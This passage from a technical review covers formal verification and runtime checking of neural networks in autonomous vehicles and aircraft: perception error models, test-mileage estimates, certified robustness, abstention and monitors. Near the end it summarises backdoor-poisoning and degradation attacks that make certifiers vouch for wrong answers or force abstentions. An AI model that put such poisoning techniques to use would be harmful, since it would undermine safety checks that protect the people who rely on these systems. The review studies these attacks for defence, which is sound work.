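The check uses rules from a tool called Prophecy, which ran the network on 5,554 other images and looked for patterns in its neuron values that accompanied large errors, meaning more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading. One rule combines eight conditions on neuron values and matched 755 of the images, all of which the network got wrong. The published model labels an accepted image "certified", but no verifier proved robustness or any other property for it. Păsăreanu and colleagues say they could not use standard robustness checks, partly because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes and uses a smoother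 activation function than ReLU.

| | All images | Images that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Position category correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading category correct | 70.0% | 76% |

The rules identify difficult images, since the network got the heading right on only 42% of the 1,983 they rejected. The gains in accuracy are modest, but they compound over several steps. With the new error rates, the chance of leaving the taxiway in three moves falls from 0.9% to about 0.4%.

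The check will probably stop the system much more often than the model predicts. The model treats each new reading as independent, so the chance of 10 rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if a shadow or a dirty lens causes the first rejection, the next nine images will probably have the same problem.

### What the error table leaves out

The calculation is exact for the model, but the model comes from a sample of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent, that they represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions do not change. A table made mostly from sunny images would give the wrong probabilities for a winter evening.

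The model also draws a new error at every step. In the simulated runs by Fremont and colleagues, the aircraft's own shadow misled the network, and a shadow stays in view for many frames. Repeated errors like this are more dangerous than scattered ones, but a table of averages does not distinguish the two. Păsăreanu and colleagues also treat position and heading errors as independent to keep the model simple, although one bad image could easily cause both.

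If the network never made a particular mistake on the test images, the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. For example, the network did not estimate a position on the right for any of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.75%. It is also among the worst errors possible, because if the aircraft is pointing straight, the controller turns it left and it leaves the taxiway.

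Păsăreanu and colleagues say that the network does not confuse left and right, but their counts include eight images on which it did, all from the bands next to the centre. They suggest that a formal proof about the network could rule out such errors. That would be a good use of a verifier, but defining which images the proof must cover would be difficult, as it usually is.

Because the probabilities are estimates, Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the chance of failure. Within two hours, FACT could not go beyond a horizon of four steps, which in their model allows three moves, only just enough for the aircraft to leave the taxiway. Even this required them to leave out errors with a count of zero. In one smaller case, they ran the calculation with and without them and found little difference, but they could not check the other cases.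 For journeys of realistic length, they therefore have a single estimate of the probability of failure, with no confidence interval.

### Allowing for limited data

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each single probability with a range that is meant to contain the true value. Their test case is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, and the perception network either detects the obstacle or misses it. They build the ranges in three steps:

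1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 metres wide.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. To be 99% confident in 20 bins at once, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.95%.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection rate within the bin.

The third step is needed because the detection rate can change a lot within a bin. In one simulation by Cleaveland and colleagues, the true rate is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. An interval of 48% to 52% might be correct for the average of that bin but wrong for a car at either end. They estimate the change by fitting a smooth curve to all the data, then extend the interval by that amount in both directions. Here the estimated change is 24.5 percentage points, so the interval becomes 23.5% to 76.5%. Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer images, which makes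 the original intervals wider.

PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest chance of a crash that probabilities within these ranges could produce. If the ranges have been widened enough, the true chance lies between these two values with the chosen level of confidence.

To test this, Cleaveland and colleagues used the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at a constant speed and ran 500 separate braking tests from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of the braking tests, which puts the true crash rate between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence. Their calculated range contained this whole interval for every bin width they tried. Without the widening step, the range was correct only for narrow bins. A model that used single estimated probabilities, as in the TaxiNet study, was wrong at every bin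 width.

The experiment is good evidence that single estimates can be misleading. But the guarantee for the new ranges depends on the fitted curve capturing the largest change within each bin, which Cleaveland and colleagues do not prove. The 181,000 results also come from only 500 approaches, all to a red Toyota Prius, so they are far from independent. And because the system crashed in two-thirds of the tests, the experiment does not show whether the ranges would be narrow enough to be useful for a system that rarely fails.

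### Separate models for separate conditions

Better intervals do not help if the images mix conditions in which the network behaves very differently. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones.

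The network is also consistently biased on the dark images. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight, the network classified it as pointing left 621 times and classified it correctly only 499 times. The controller responds to that error by turning right, so the mistakes push the aircraft in one direction.

Watson and colleagues built a separate model for each condition and joined the models in sequence. A scenario is 20 steps in one condition, and failure means leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees. For each scenario, they calculate the chance of failure from every starting state and where the aircraft is likely to end up if it does not fail. Those likely end states become the starting states for the next scenario. The table shows the highest failure probability over two scenarios when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line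 and pointing straight.

| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One model for all images | 0.307 |

The single model in effect changes the lighting at random at every step. Its result is about 10 times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark. An operator who saw only the 0.307 could not tell that the obvious first measure is to avoid using the system in the dark.

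Often nobody knows in advance which conditions will occur or in what order. Watson and colleagues prove a rule for this case. Suppose that, from any allowed starting distribution, each scenario fails with probability at most ε, and that an aircraft that survives always ends in another allowed distribution. Then the chance of failure over k scenarios, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright scenarios alone, the rule holds with ε = 0.01, so the limit after 10 scenarios is 9.6%. The rule required ε = 0.306 to cover any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, which raises the limit after 10 scenarios to 97%, a valid but almost uninformative limit.

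The rule is much more useful when some scenarios are very safe. In a simplified model of a small racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner, the failure probability on a straight section was zero, so it is also zero for any number of straight sections in a row. Four right turns in a row had a failure probability of at most 0.069, compared with 0.338 for four left turns. A designer could consider allowing the car on clockwise tracks while improving its left turns. This assumes the controller always has the correct section type, as it does in the model.

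Watson and colleagues advise taking their failure probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models greatly simplify the real systems. Dividing the images by brightness also accounts only for brightness. If another condition, such as rain or a worn centre line, affects the network just as strongly, someone has to identify it before giving it its own images and model.

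## When can a proof replace samples, and when can it only supplement them?

The failure probabilities calculated for TaxiNet all depend on a sample of images. A proof removes that dependence for whatever it covers. This is most useful for rare failures, which need the most samples to estimate.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

The familiar estimate that self-driving cars need billions of miles of testing comes from Kalra and Paddock. Later papers tend to simplify it. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) cites it as "tens of billions of miles", but Kalra and Paddock give very different figures for different claims.

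In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose self-driving cars have a death rate λ that is 20% lower than this human rate, λ_H. After n miles, the standard error of their measured rate is √(λ/n). To show an improvement at 95% confidence, the measured rate must be at least 1.645 standard errors below λ_H. For an 80% chance of passing this test, the true rate must be another 0.842 standard errors lower. Therefore

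λ_H − λ = (1.645 + 0.842) · √(λ/n), which gives n = λ · (2.487 / (λ_H − λ))².

With λ_H = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and λ = 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, n is 11.3 billion miles, or about 18 billion kilometres. Over that distance, testers would expect about 99 deaths at rate λ, compared with 124 at rate λ_H. The table gives the distances for other claims, all at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
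|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if none occur during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than the human rate, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the billions of miles therefore apply only to deaths. They also depend on how much safer the cars are than human drivers, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human death rate were known exactly and constant, when in fact it changes and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

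A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would need 518 years to cover 11 billion miles. A fleet of 10,000 would need about five years, but a developer operating that many cars has probably already released the product.

A proof can't fill this gap by itself, because fatal crashes have many causes and a proof about one network rules out at most some of them. It might replace only the samples needed to show that one particular kind of failure is rare.

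### The case for replacement

A proof covers every case in its set, however unlikely, whether it arises by chance or by attack. For example, a proof about every one-pixel change to the traffic-light photograph would have to cover the green pixel.

Proofs are also easier to redo after a system changes. Strictly, a car with new software is a new system, so its test mileage starts again from zero. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues score formal methods, simulated tests and road tests from 0 to 10 on several criteria. They rate formal methods best for the effort of re-checking after an update, because engineers often need to change only a small part of the proof.

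These scores are judgements rather than measurements, and they mostly concern mathematical models of how vehicles move. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights, so the verifier has to start again. This requires no human help, and each proof in the fog study took only a few minutes, but the new network may fail a property that the old one satisfied.

The same comparison puts formal methods last for realism and road tests first.

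### Objections and replies

A proof can leave out the conditions that matter. The fog certificates do not cover rain, and no certificate covers a hazard that nobody thought to include. Testers also choose their cases, though, and a proof's written input set at least makes the omissions visible. This argument for proofs is good when the alternative is simulation, because someone has to program every simulated condition, but weaker when the alternative is driving on real roads, which can reveal hazards that nobody had listed.

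Another objection is that a proof describes a model, while accidents happen to physical equipment. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification?*, writes a safety argument as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

A proof shows that a system meets a requirement if certain assumptions hold. In 2005, such an assumption failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia. The unit that measures the aircraft's motion had a restart routine designed for at most one faulty accelerometer. Two were faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random readings. A proof that assumed at most one faulty accelerometer would have been valid but would not have prevented the incident. The routine was ordinary software, but proofs about neural networks have the same limitation.

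Writing down a proof's assumptions lets engineers check them, in some cases while the system is running. Rushby accepts that monitoring the assumption directly would not have worked on the 777, because a system can't always tell which of its components are faulty. Simulated tests also depend on assumptions, since they use models of the sensors and the vehicle.

Many important properties, such as whether an image shows a pedestrian, have no formal definition. Engineers can work around this by proving that a detector's answer is stable near a labelled image, or by training another network to recognise the condition, as Cheng and colleagues did for right-hand bends. Both methods need labelled images, so they still rely on samples. A more basic difficulty is that the requirement for an object detector is usually, as Bensalem and colleagues note, a maximum error rate. That rate depends on how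 often each situation occurs, which a verifier cannot determine from the network's weights.

The last objection is that verifiers can handle only problems of limited size. Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that robustness verifiers could handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changing inputs. Verifiers have improved since then, but the trade-off remains. In the 2026 competition, for example, the problems for the largest network allowed only one pixel to change.

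Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying a large network by verifying a small imitation of it, as in the fog study, provided that the small network is the one that drives the car. They can also use a contract on the large network's estimates, as for TaxiNet, but then they need tests or monitoring to check whether the network meets it.

A faster verifier still cannot prove a property that is false. Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures in machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect model of a real-world task is unlikely to exist. Certified training can make more properties true, but it usually reduces accuracy.

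### Four conditions for replacement

Suppose engineers want to claim that a network's output will never cause a particular accident. The verifier has proved that f(x) satisfies a property P for every input x in a set X. The claim follows if four conditions hold:

1. **The property:** engineers can write P down precisely.
2. **The input set:** X contains every input that the network will receive in its operating conditions.
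3. **The tool:** the verifier is sound, and the deployed network gives the outputs that the verifier analysed.
4. **The link to safety:** a separate proof shows that the accident cannot happen as long as every output satisfies P, and its model of the vehicle is accurate.

If all four hold, sampling the network for this kind of failure adds nothing. In practice there is usually some doubt about the last three. Let a be the probability that a journey includes an input outside X, b the probability that the tool or the deployed network is wrong in a way that matters, and c the probability that the vehicle departs from its model. The probability of the accident on that journey is then at most

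a + b + c.

To show that the accident happens on fewer than one in a million journeys, engineers must at least show that a is below one in a million. If they do this by sampling, the 3/n rule requires about 3 million independent journeys with no input outside X. They would need the same number of accident-free journeys to test for the accident directly, without a proof.

A proof therefore saves the most sampling when engineers can separately guarantee that inputs stay within the set it covers. If the inputs are five numbers, for example, a simple run-time check can compare each with its permitted range. If the set covers only part of the operating conditions, engineers can still combine the proof with samples from the rest.

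### Three tasks compared

| | Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Lane keeping (the fog study) | Pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Limits on the advice given in each situation | A limit on the steering deviation | Only stability near labelled images |
| Input set | Ranges of five numbers | Blended images from recorded positions | Small neighbourhoods of chosen images |
| Tool | Three tools solved all 186 competition problems | One tool, on small networks | Tools can handle small, simplified detectors |
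| Link to safety | Possible, with models of both aircraft and the pilot | Weak, because the proof averages errors over a lap | Depends on how many missed frames the braking system can tolerate |
| What a proof can replace | Tests of the network's advice | Tests of more fog strengths at the same positions | Searches for harmful small changes to an image |

Proofs come closest to fully replacing samples for ACAS Xu. If a verifier proves that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching, testing more of those situations for that property is pointless. However, verifiers found counterexamples in 47 of the 186 competition problems, so these networks do not have every property that researchers have checked. Good advice also doesn't keep aircraft apart if the pilot ignores it or the sensors report the wrong distance, so flight tests and sensor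 data are still needed to assess those risks.

For lane keeping, a proof can only supplement test drives. The certified network used the car's entire lane margin in low sun on the arterial road, and the researchers knew this only from driving there.

The proofs available for pedestrian detection are further from the safety requirement. Measuring how often a detector misses someone in dark clothing takes a representative set of labelled images, no matter how many stability proofs there are. Proofs are useful here mainly against an attacker who can make small changes to an image.

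### What samples must still establish

Engineers need real data to find out whether real inputs fall within the verified set. The fog blends fail this test if it is applied strictly, because at each camera position they form a single line through a space with thousands of dimensions, and ordinary camera noise is enough to move a photograph off it. Engineers could let every pixel vary slightly around each blend and then measure how many real foggy images fall inside the larger set, but this would also widen the proven limits on the steering.

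Such measurements can take less work than tests for failures, because nobody has to label the images or judge the outcome. Engineers can also reuse some of them after retraining the network, but not all, because the retrained network steers differently and the camera therefore records the road from different positions.

The vehicle model needs physical tests. Engineers could check the fog study's drift formula by introducing a constant steering error on a test track and measuring the drift on dry and wet surfaces. A modest number of runs could be enough, because the drift should appear in every run. These runs would provide little evidence about rare conditions, such as a patch of ice.

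Finally, engineers can run recorded images through the car's own computer and compare its outputs with those of the verified network. This should catch common mismatches, but analyzing the computer's rounding gives stronger assurance against deliberately hidden ones.

### What standards and regulators accept

In aviation, formal analysis can already replace some tests of conventional software under DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Developers must still run tests on the target computer. But software that meets its requirements can still be unsafe if those requirements are wrong. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps was giving correct commands but could not transmit them, and the backup did not take over.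 Rushby traces the problem to faulty requirements.

Standards for automated vehicles rely more on a safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence. Three of them are especially relevant:

- **ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a network misreading a scene. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, found that its preliminary version had no strict criteria for robustness. The full standard followed in 2022.
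- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard.
- **UL 4600** sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. Its third edition appeared in 2023.

None of the three requires a formal proof about a neural network or specifies when a proof can replace testing. Bensalem and colleagues complain that standards in this field offer high-level principles and leave concrete methods to developers.

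The EU Aviation Safety Agency published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that assist people. A second issue in 2024 extended it to systems that work in a team with people, and listed formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained model is stable. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

A UN forum approved the newest rules for cars in June 2026. They consist of a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Countries that have signed up to the Global Technical Regulation, including the United States, decide how to bring it into their own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but the UN Regulation is still a draft. The United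 Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules set no fixed test procedures and do not apply to driver-assistance features such as lane keeping. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense because no manufacturer could realistically drive enough test miles before release to demonstrate a lower death rate.

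Testing is still central. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a provision requiring assessors to check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Because real-world tests are one of the three required kinds, Foretellix, which sells testing software, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence. A manufacturer could probably include a proof as supporting evidence, but this provision leaves little room for it to replace any of the three kinds of test.

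The rules also require manufacturers to choose and justify a measure of coverage, and proofs could help them do so. A European Commission proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists four things to measure: the operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. It adds that none of them is enough alone. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues suggest crediting each tested scenario with a "coverage volume", which treats similar scenarios as safe too. That would have been a mistake for the clear-trained network on the arterial road, which coped worse with thinner fog than with full-strength fog. A proof over the whole range of fog densities can show whether the credit is justified.

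## What does it mean when a certificate fails?

Verification can replace sampling only when it produces a proof. If the verifier finds no proof before release, engineers can change the network, the input set or the verifier. Some systems also run a verifier on each new input during operation, and when it finds no proof, the system must immediately accept or reject the uncertified answer. The implications for that answer depend on why the verifier failed.

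If the verifier has found a counterexample, the network gives a different answer for some input within distance ε, and a better verifier would not change that. The current answer may still be right, but noise or tampering smaller than ε could have altered it.

If the bounds were too loose, the network may well be robust at this input, and a tighter method might prove it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, measured this looseness on a network of 100 neurons, small enough to calculate the true robust distance exactly. Where a fast verifier certified any distance at all, that distance was between 44% and 100% of the true one, so a network can be robust to more than twice the distance that such a verifier proves.

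Verification that runs out of time also leaves robustness undecided, although more time might produce a result. A car that steers five times a second cannot wait, so it has to treat the network's answer as not certified.

Finally, the input may lie outside the conditions that the proof assumed, in which case neither the proof nor the test record supports the network's answer. A local robustness check usually misses this problem. If a network trained only in clear weather receives an image of a snowy road, it may give the same answer for every image within ε of that one, and the check will pass.

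### Why a counterexample does not make an answer wrong

Suppose x is how far the road actually bends to the right, and a network steers right when x is positive and left when x is negative. At x = 0.05 it correctly steers right. If ε is 0.1, then x = −0.05 is a counterexample, because the network steers left there, which is also correct. Every classifier that gives more than one answer has boundaries between answers, like the one at x = 0 here, and it cannot be locally robust at inputs close to them.

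Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that any check based on local robustness is over-cautious, even with a complete verifier. To defend against an attack, a system has to determine whether the current input could be an altered version of a genuine input that would get a different answer. Many counterexamples would never occur as genuine inputs, but they still make the check fail.

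A certificate does not show that an answer is right, either. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) used certified training on data that included some deliberately mislabelled digits with a hidden marker. On average, the resulting classifiers were right on only 8.8% of new images with the marker. The verifier still certified 93.6% of the answers at the largest distance tested, so most of those certificates were for wrong answers.

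### Accuracy with and without a certificate

Certified answers tend to be more accurate than uncertified ones on ordinary inputs. The difference depends on the network and on the distance the certificate must cover. Few papers publish the two accuracies separately, but other published figures give estimates or limits.

For example, one network in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* classifies 97.0% of digits correctly, and 62.8% of digits are both correctly classified and certified. The remaining 34.2% that it classifies correctly have no certificate. At most 37.2% of all digits are uncertified, so the network's accuracy on uncertified digits is at least 92%. The table gives similar calculations for other networks. The first two distances in it are the permitted change per pixel, and the others are straight-line distances between images.

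| Network | Distance | Accuracy when certified | Accuracy when not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training (Liu and colleagues) | 0.01 | About 99.6% | About 74% |
| Digits, ordinary training (Lorenz and colleagues) | 0.05 | Not reported | At least 98% |
| Digits, GloRo net | 0.3 | At least 99% | At least 77% |
| Digits, GloRo net | 1.58 | At least 95% | At least 92% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, GloRo net | 0.14 | At least 72% | At least 45% |

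In the second row, the verifier certified only 3.5% of the answers, although the network was right on 98.3% of the images, so a failed certificate gave almost no reason to doubt an answer. In the first row, the verifier certified about 96% of answers, so a failure was unusual and gave much more reason for doubt.

The signal is also weaker for less accurate networks. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy. The average certified distance was 0.0017 for correctly classified images and 0.0009 for misclassified ones. It was also 0.0017 for images altered by one common attack, so the distance could not separate those images from correctly classified ones.

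### Trading wrong answers for abstentions

A system can abstain, or give no answer, whenever it cannot certify one. Requiring a larger certified distance removes more wrong answers but also discards more right ones. Liu and colleagues report both rates for a digit classifier with 98.62% accuracy, which would get 138 of 10,000 images wrong. For those 10,000 images, the rates give roughly the following counts.

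| Required distance | Abstentions | Wrong answers remaining | Abstentions that discard a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 138 | – |
| 0.006 | 68 | 70 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 399 | 35 | 74% |
| 0.014 | 1,416 | 4 | 91% |
| 0.016 | 2,505 | 0 | 94% |

The first 68 abstentions remove about half of the errors. Removing the last four errors takes more than 1,000 extra abstentions, nearly all on images that the network classifies correctly. The rates come from only 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the measured rates of zero are uncertain. By the 3/n rule, using the distance of 0.006 could still reject up to 3% of right answers, or about 300 images.

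GloRo nets make abstention part of the network. Suppose class j has the highest score, y_j, and each class i has a limit K_i on how fast its score can change. The score for "not certified" is

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε].

This is the most any rival could gain on the leader within distance ε. If the top two scores are 5 and 2, both limits are 4 and ε is 0.3, the rival can reach at most 2 + (4 + 4) × 0.3 = 4.4. The network answers because 4.4 is less than 5. With a top score of 4, it would abstain.

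GloRo training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a network with standard training was right on 85.7% of images and the GloRo net on 77.0%, before counting abstentions. The GloRo net may give more wrong answers on these images, depending on how many of its errors it turns into abstentions. It does better under attack. A standard attack cut the standard network's accuracy to 31.9%, while for 58.4% of the test images, the GloRo net is guaranteed to answer correctly or abstain when an attacker changes the image by no more than the certified distance.

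<br>

### A cascade of checks

Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, try to avoid unnecessary abstentions without running a slow verifier on every input. Their cascade has three steps:

1. Run a cheap sound check. If it proves robustness, accept the answer.
2. Otherwise, run a cheap search for a counterexample, which follows the network's gradients towards a different answer. If it finds one, use the fallback.
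3. If neither step settles the matter, run an exact verifier. Accept the answer if it finds a proof, and use the fallback if it finds a counterexample.

They tested it on two small networks trained with GloRo. One classifies handwritten digits, and the other estimates how alert a driver is from measurements of the car and the driver's body in a driving simulator. The fast check was the GloRo comparison of scores, and the exact verifier was Marabou.

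| Inputs and distance | Proved by the cheap check | Refuted by the search | Sent to the exact verifier | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 digits, 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.77% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 digits, 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.46% | 0.18% |
| 11,819 driver records, 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 9.87% | 1.38% |
| 11,819 driver records, 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 12.13% | 1.23% |

Some inputs stayed unresolved because Marabou accepts only linear constraints, which can't exactly describe the ball of inputs within a given straight-line distance. Mangal and Păsăreanu therefore searched for counterexamples in the largest box inside the ball and tried to prove robustness for the smallest box around it. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the outer box is 28 times as wide as the inner one, so the inner box can contain no counterexample even when the proof fails for the outer one.

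The exact verifier ran rarely, as hoped, but it also prevented almost no abstentions. It proved robustness for about two driver records (0.02%) at the smaller distance and for no inputs in the other three tests. In every other case it resolved, it found a counterexample, which leads to the same fallback as having no proof. Even if every unresolved input were robust, a perfect verifier would have prevented abstention on at most 1.4% of decisions. For these networks, a system could skip the exact verifier and behave almost identically. Exact verification might matter more for networks without certified training, where fast bounds are much looser.

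Mangal and Păsăreanu do not report running times, but other measurements give an idea of how much slower exact checks are. The GloRo check took 0.4 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. Exact checks by Liu and colleagues averaged 11 seconds each on their 100-neuron network. If the driver network needed 11 seconds per exact check, checking the 9.87% of records that reached that stage would add 1.1 seconds to the average decision. Each of those records would still wait 11 seconds, so a moving car would need a time limit.

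*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) suggests using several strong attacks in place of the exact check. If they all fail, the answer is probably robust, but the system has no proof.

### Attacks that trigger abstention

If a network abstains when it cannot certify an input, an attacker who cannot make it give a wrong answer may still be able to make it abstain. Leino and colleagues show that a small change to an input can do this by moving it closer to a decision boundary without crossing it. To rule this out, the network must be robust within a distance of 2ε of the original input. Then, if an attacker moves the input by ε, every point within ε of the new position still gets the same answer.

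Lorenz and colleagues found that tampered images equal to 1% of the training data cut the certified share of inputs carrying a hidden marker by up to 95 percentage points. Accuracy and certified robustness on ordinary images barely changed, so tests before release would probably not reveal the problem. The existing defences they tried had little effect.

They express the average cost of a decision as

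c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. Suppose the network takes 5 milliseconds and the fallback is a person who takes 5 seconds. At an abstention rate of 4%, the average is 0.2 seconds. At 95% it is 4.8 seconds, and the reviewers have 24 times as much work. Engineers therefore need to plan the fallback for the rate that an attacker could cause, which may be far above the rate in testing.

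### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A local robustness check can pass on an input unlike any in the training data, so a system needs another way to detect such inputs. One option is an activation monitor. The one in the Audi study warns when a neuron's value leaves the range seen in training. Another version records which neurons are on and off, and warns about combinations that did not occur in training.

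Small, harmless changes to an input can make the monitor raise false alarms. If a neuron ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in training, a slight change in the light might take it to 0.91. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reduces this problem with bound propagation. For each training image, the method calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could take if every pixel changed by up to Δ. The monitor's ranges then include all of these values.

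This guarantees that an image within Δ of any training image never triggers a warning. A very unfamiliar image can still produce neuron values inside the ranges and so trigger no warning. Wider ranges make this more likely and enlarge the set that a verifier must cover if a safety proof relies on the monitor.

On a laboratory race track, the method cut false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. But at five decisions a second, 0.125% would still mean a false alarm every 160 seconds on average. Cheng also found monitors with no false alarms, but they raised few warnings when conditions had changed.

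### Checking a control certificate a few seconds ahead

Engineers may want to prove that a controller never lets its system enter an unsafe state. One kind of control certificate, a barrier function, assigns a number to every state. The number must be zero or more at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and the system's motion must never take it from zero to below zero. If all three conditions hold, the system can never enter an unsafe state.

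The barrier function can itself be a neural network, and verifying it over every possible state can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the states that the system could reach soon:

1. Calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within the look-ahead time, given the limits on its controls.
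2. If the region contains no unsafe state, continue.
3. Otherwise, find a point between the current state and the unsafe state where the barrier function is zero.
4. Check the certificate's conditions around that point and along the rest of the zero boundary inside the region. A ReLU network is linear in each small piece of the region, so each check is quick.
5. If a condition fails, raise a warning and switch to a backup controller.

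The monitor must look far enough ahead to leave time to react. If it observes the system every 0.1 seconds and the backup needs 5 seconds to make the system safe, each check must cover the next 5.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another. An ordinary verifier timed out after two hours on one barrier function with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor then found violations of the certificate's conditions, which showed that the certificate was false. In runs from 323 random starting states, it detected violations in 5 runs with a look-ahead of 4 seconds and in 164 with a look-ahead of 20 seconds. A longer look-ahead covers more states, including many that the satellite may never enter, so a warning does not mean that the satellite is about to become unsafe.

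The checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, well within the satellite's 100-millisecond control interval. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and checks take longer near the zero boundary, where the monitor has more pieces to examine. The backup controller also has the least time to act there, so a warning could come too late.

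## How can a car check that its driver is attentive or that the road is clear?

A system that rejects every uncertified answer also rejects many correct ones. Engineers can instead measure how often a network is right when a check passes and when it fails, then design a controller that uses both the answer and the check result. Researchers have tried this in a system that estimates a driver's attention. Wrongly reporting that the road is clear can cause a crash even if it happens only once, so a different approach for obstacles requires the perception system to supply physical evidence that a much simpler program can check.

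### A separate error table for each check result

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, present DeepDECS, a method that uses error tables like those for TaxiNet to design a new controller:

1. Run the network and all the checks on every test image or reading, and group the results by which checks passed. Two checks give four groups.
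2. Build a separate confusion matrix for each group.
3. Write a Markov model of the system as if perception were perfect. A software tool then adds the errors from the matrices.
4. Search for controllers that meet the safety limits in this model.

Let C_v[k, k′] be the number of test inputs of true class k that the network classified as k′ with check results v, and let N_k be the number of test inputs of class k. The model uses the probability

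p = C_v[k, k′] / N_k.

The controller has no access to the true class, so it has to choose its action based on the network's answer and the check results. The search usually produces a set of controllers, none of which can be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. The engineers then pick one.

### A robot that can wait or go

In one test case, a simulated robot travels between waypoints while another object moves nearby. At each waypoint, a small network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller waits or proceeds. At least 90% of journeys must be collision-free, and the robot should also be quick.

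The check in this example is a confidence threshold. The network assigns a probability to each answer, which Calinescu and colleagues first adjust to match how often such answers are right. The check passes if the top probability is at least 0.8. They call this a verification technique, but it is not a proof, and it gives no information about neighbouring inputs. These are the counts for 49,000 test inputs:

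| True situation | Check passed, network says "collision course" | Check passed, network says "no collision course" | Check failed, network says "collision course" | Check failed, network says "no collision course" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
| No collision course | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The network's output of "no collision course" is wrong in 180 of 25,275 cases (0.7%) when the check passes and in 353 of 8,924 cases (4.0%) when it fails.

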